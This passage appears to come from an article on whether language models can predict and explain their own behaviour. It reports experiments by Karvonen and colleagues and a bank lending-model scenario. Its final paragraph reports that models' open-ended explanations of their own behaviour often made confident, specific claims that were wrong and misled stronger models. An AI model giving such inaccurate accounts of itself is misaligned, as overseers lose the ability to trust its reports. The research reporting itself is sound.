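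The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions about Qwen's behaviour, and Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. The two models also did equally well when both were trained on questions about Llama. But other researchers, using the same two models, found that a model predicts itself better than the other model does in hint tests, so the matter isn't settled. If Karvonen and colleagues are right, the bank could train a separate model to predict its lending model's decisions as well as the lending model itself could.

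The researchers also trained the models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, which could include causes that nobody had suspected. These explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained models would do, but misled stronger ones because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.
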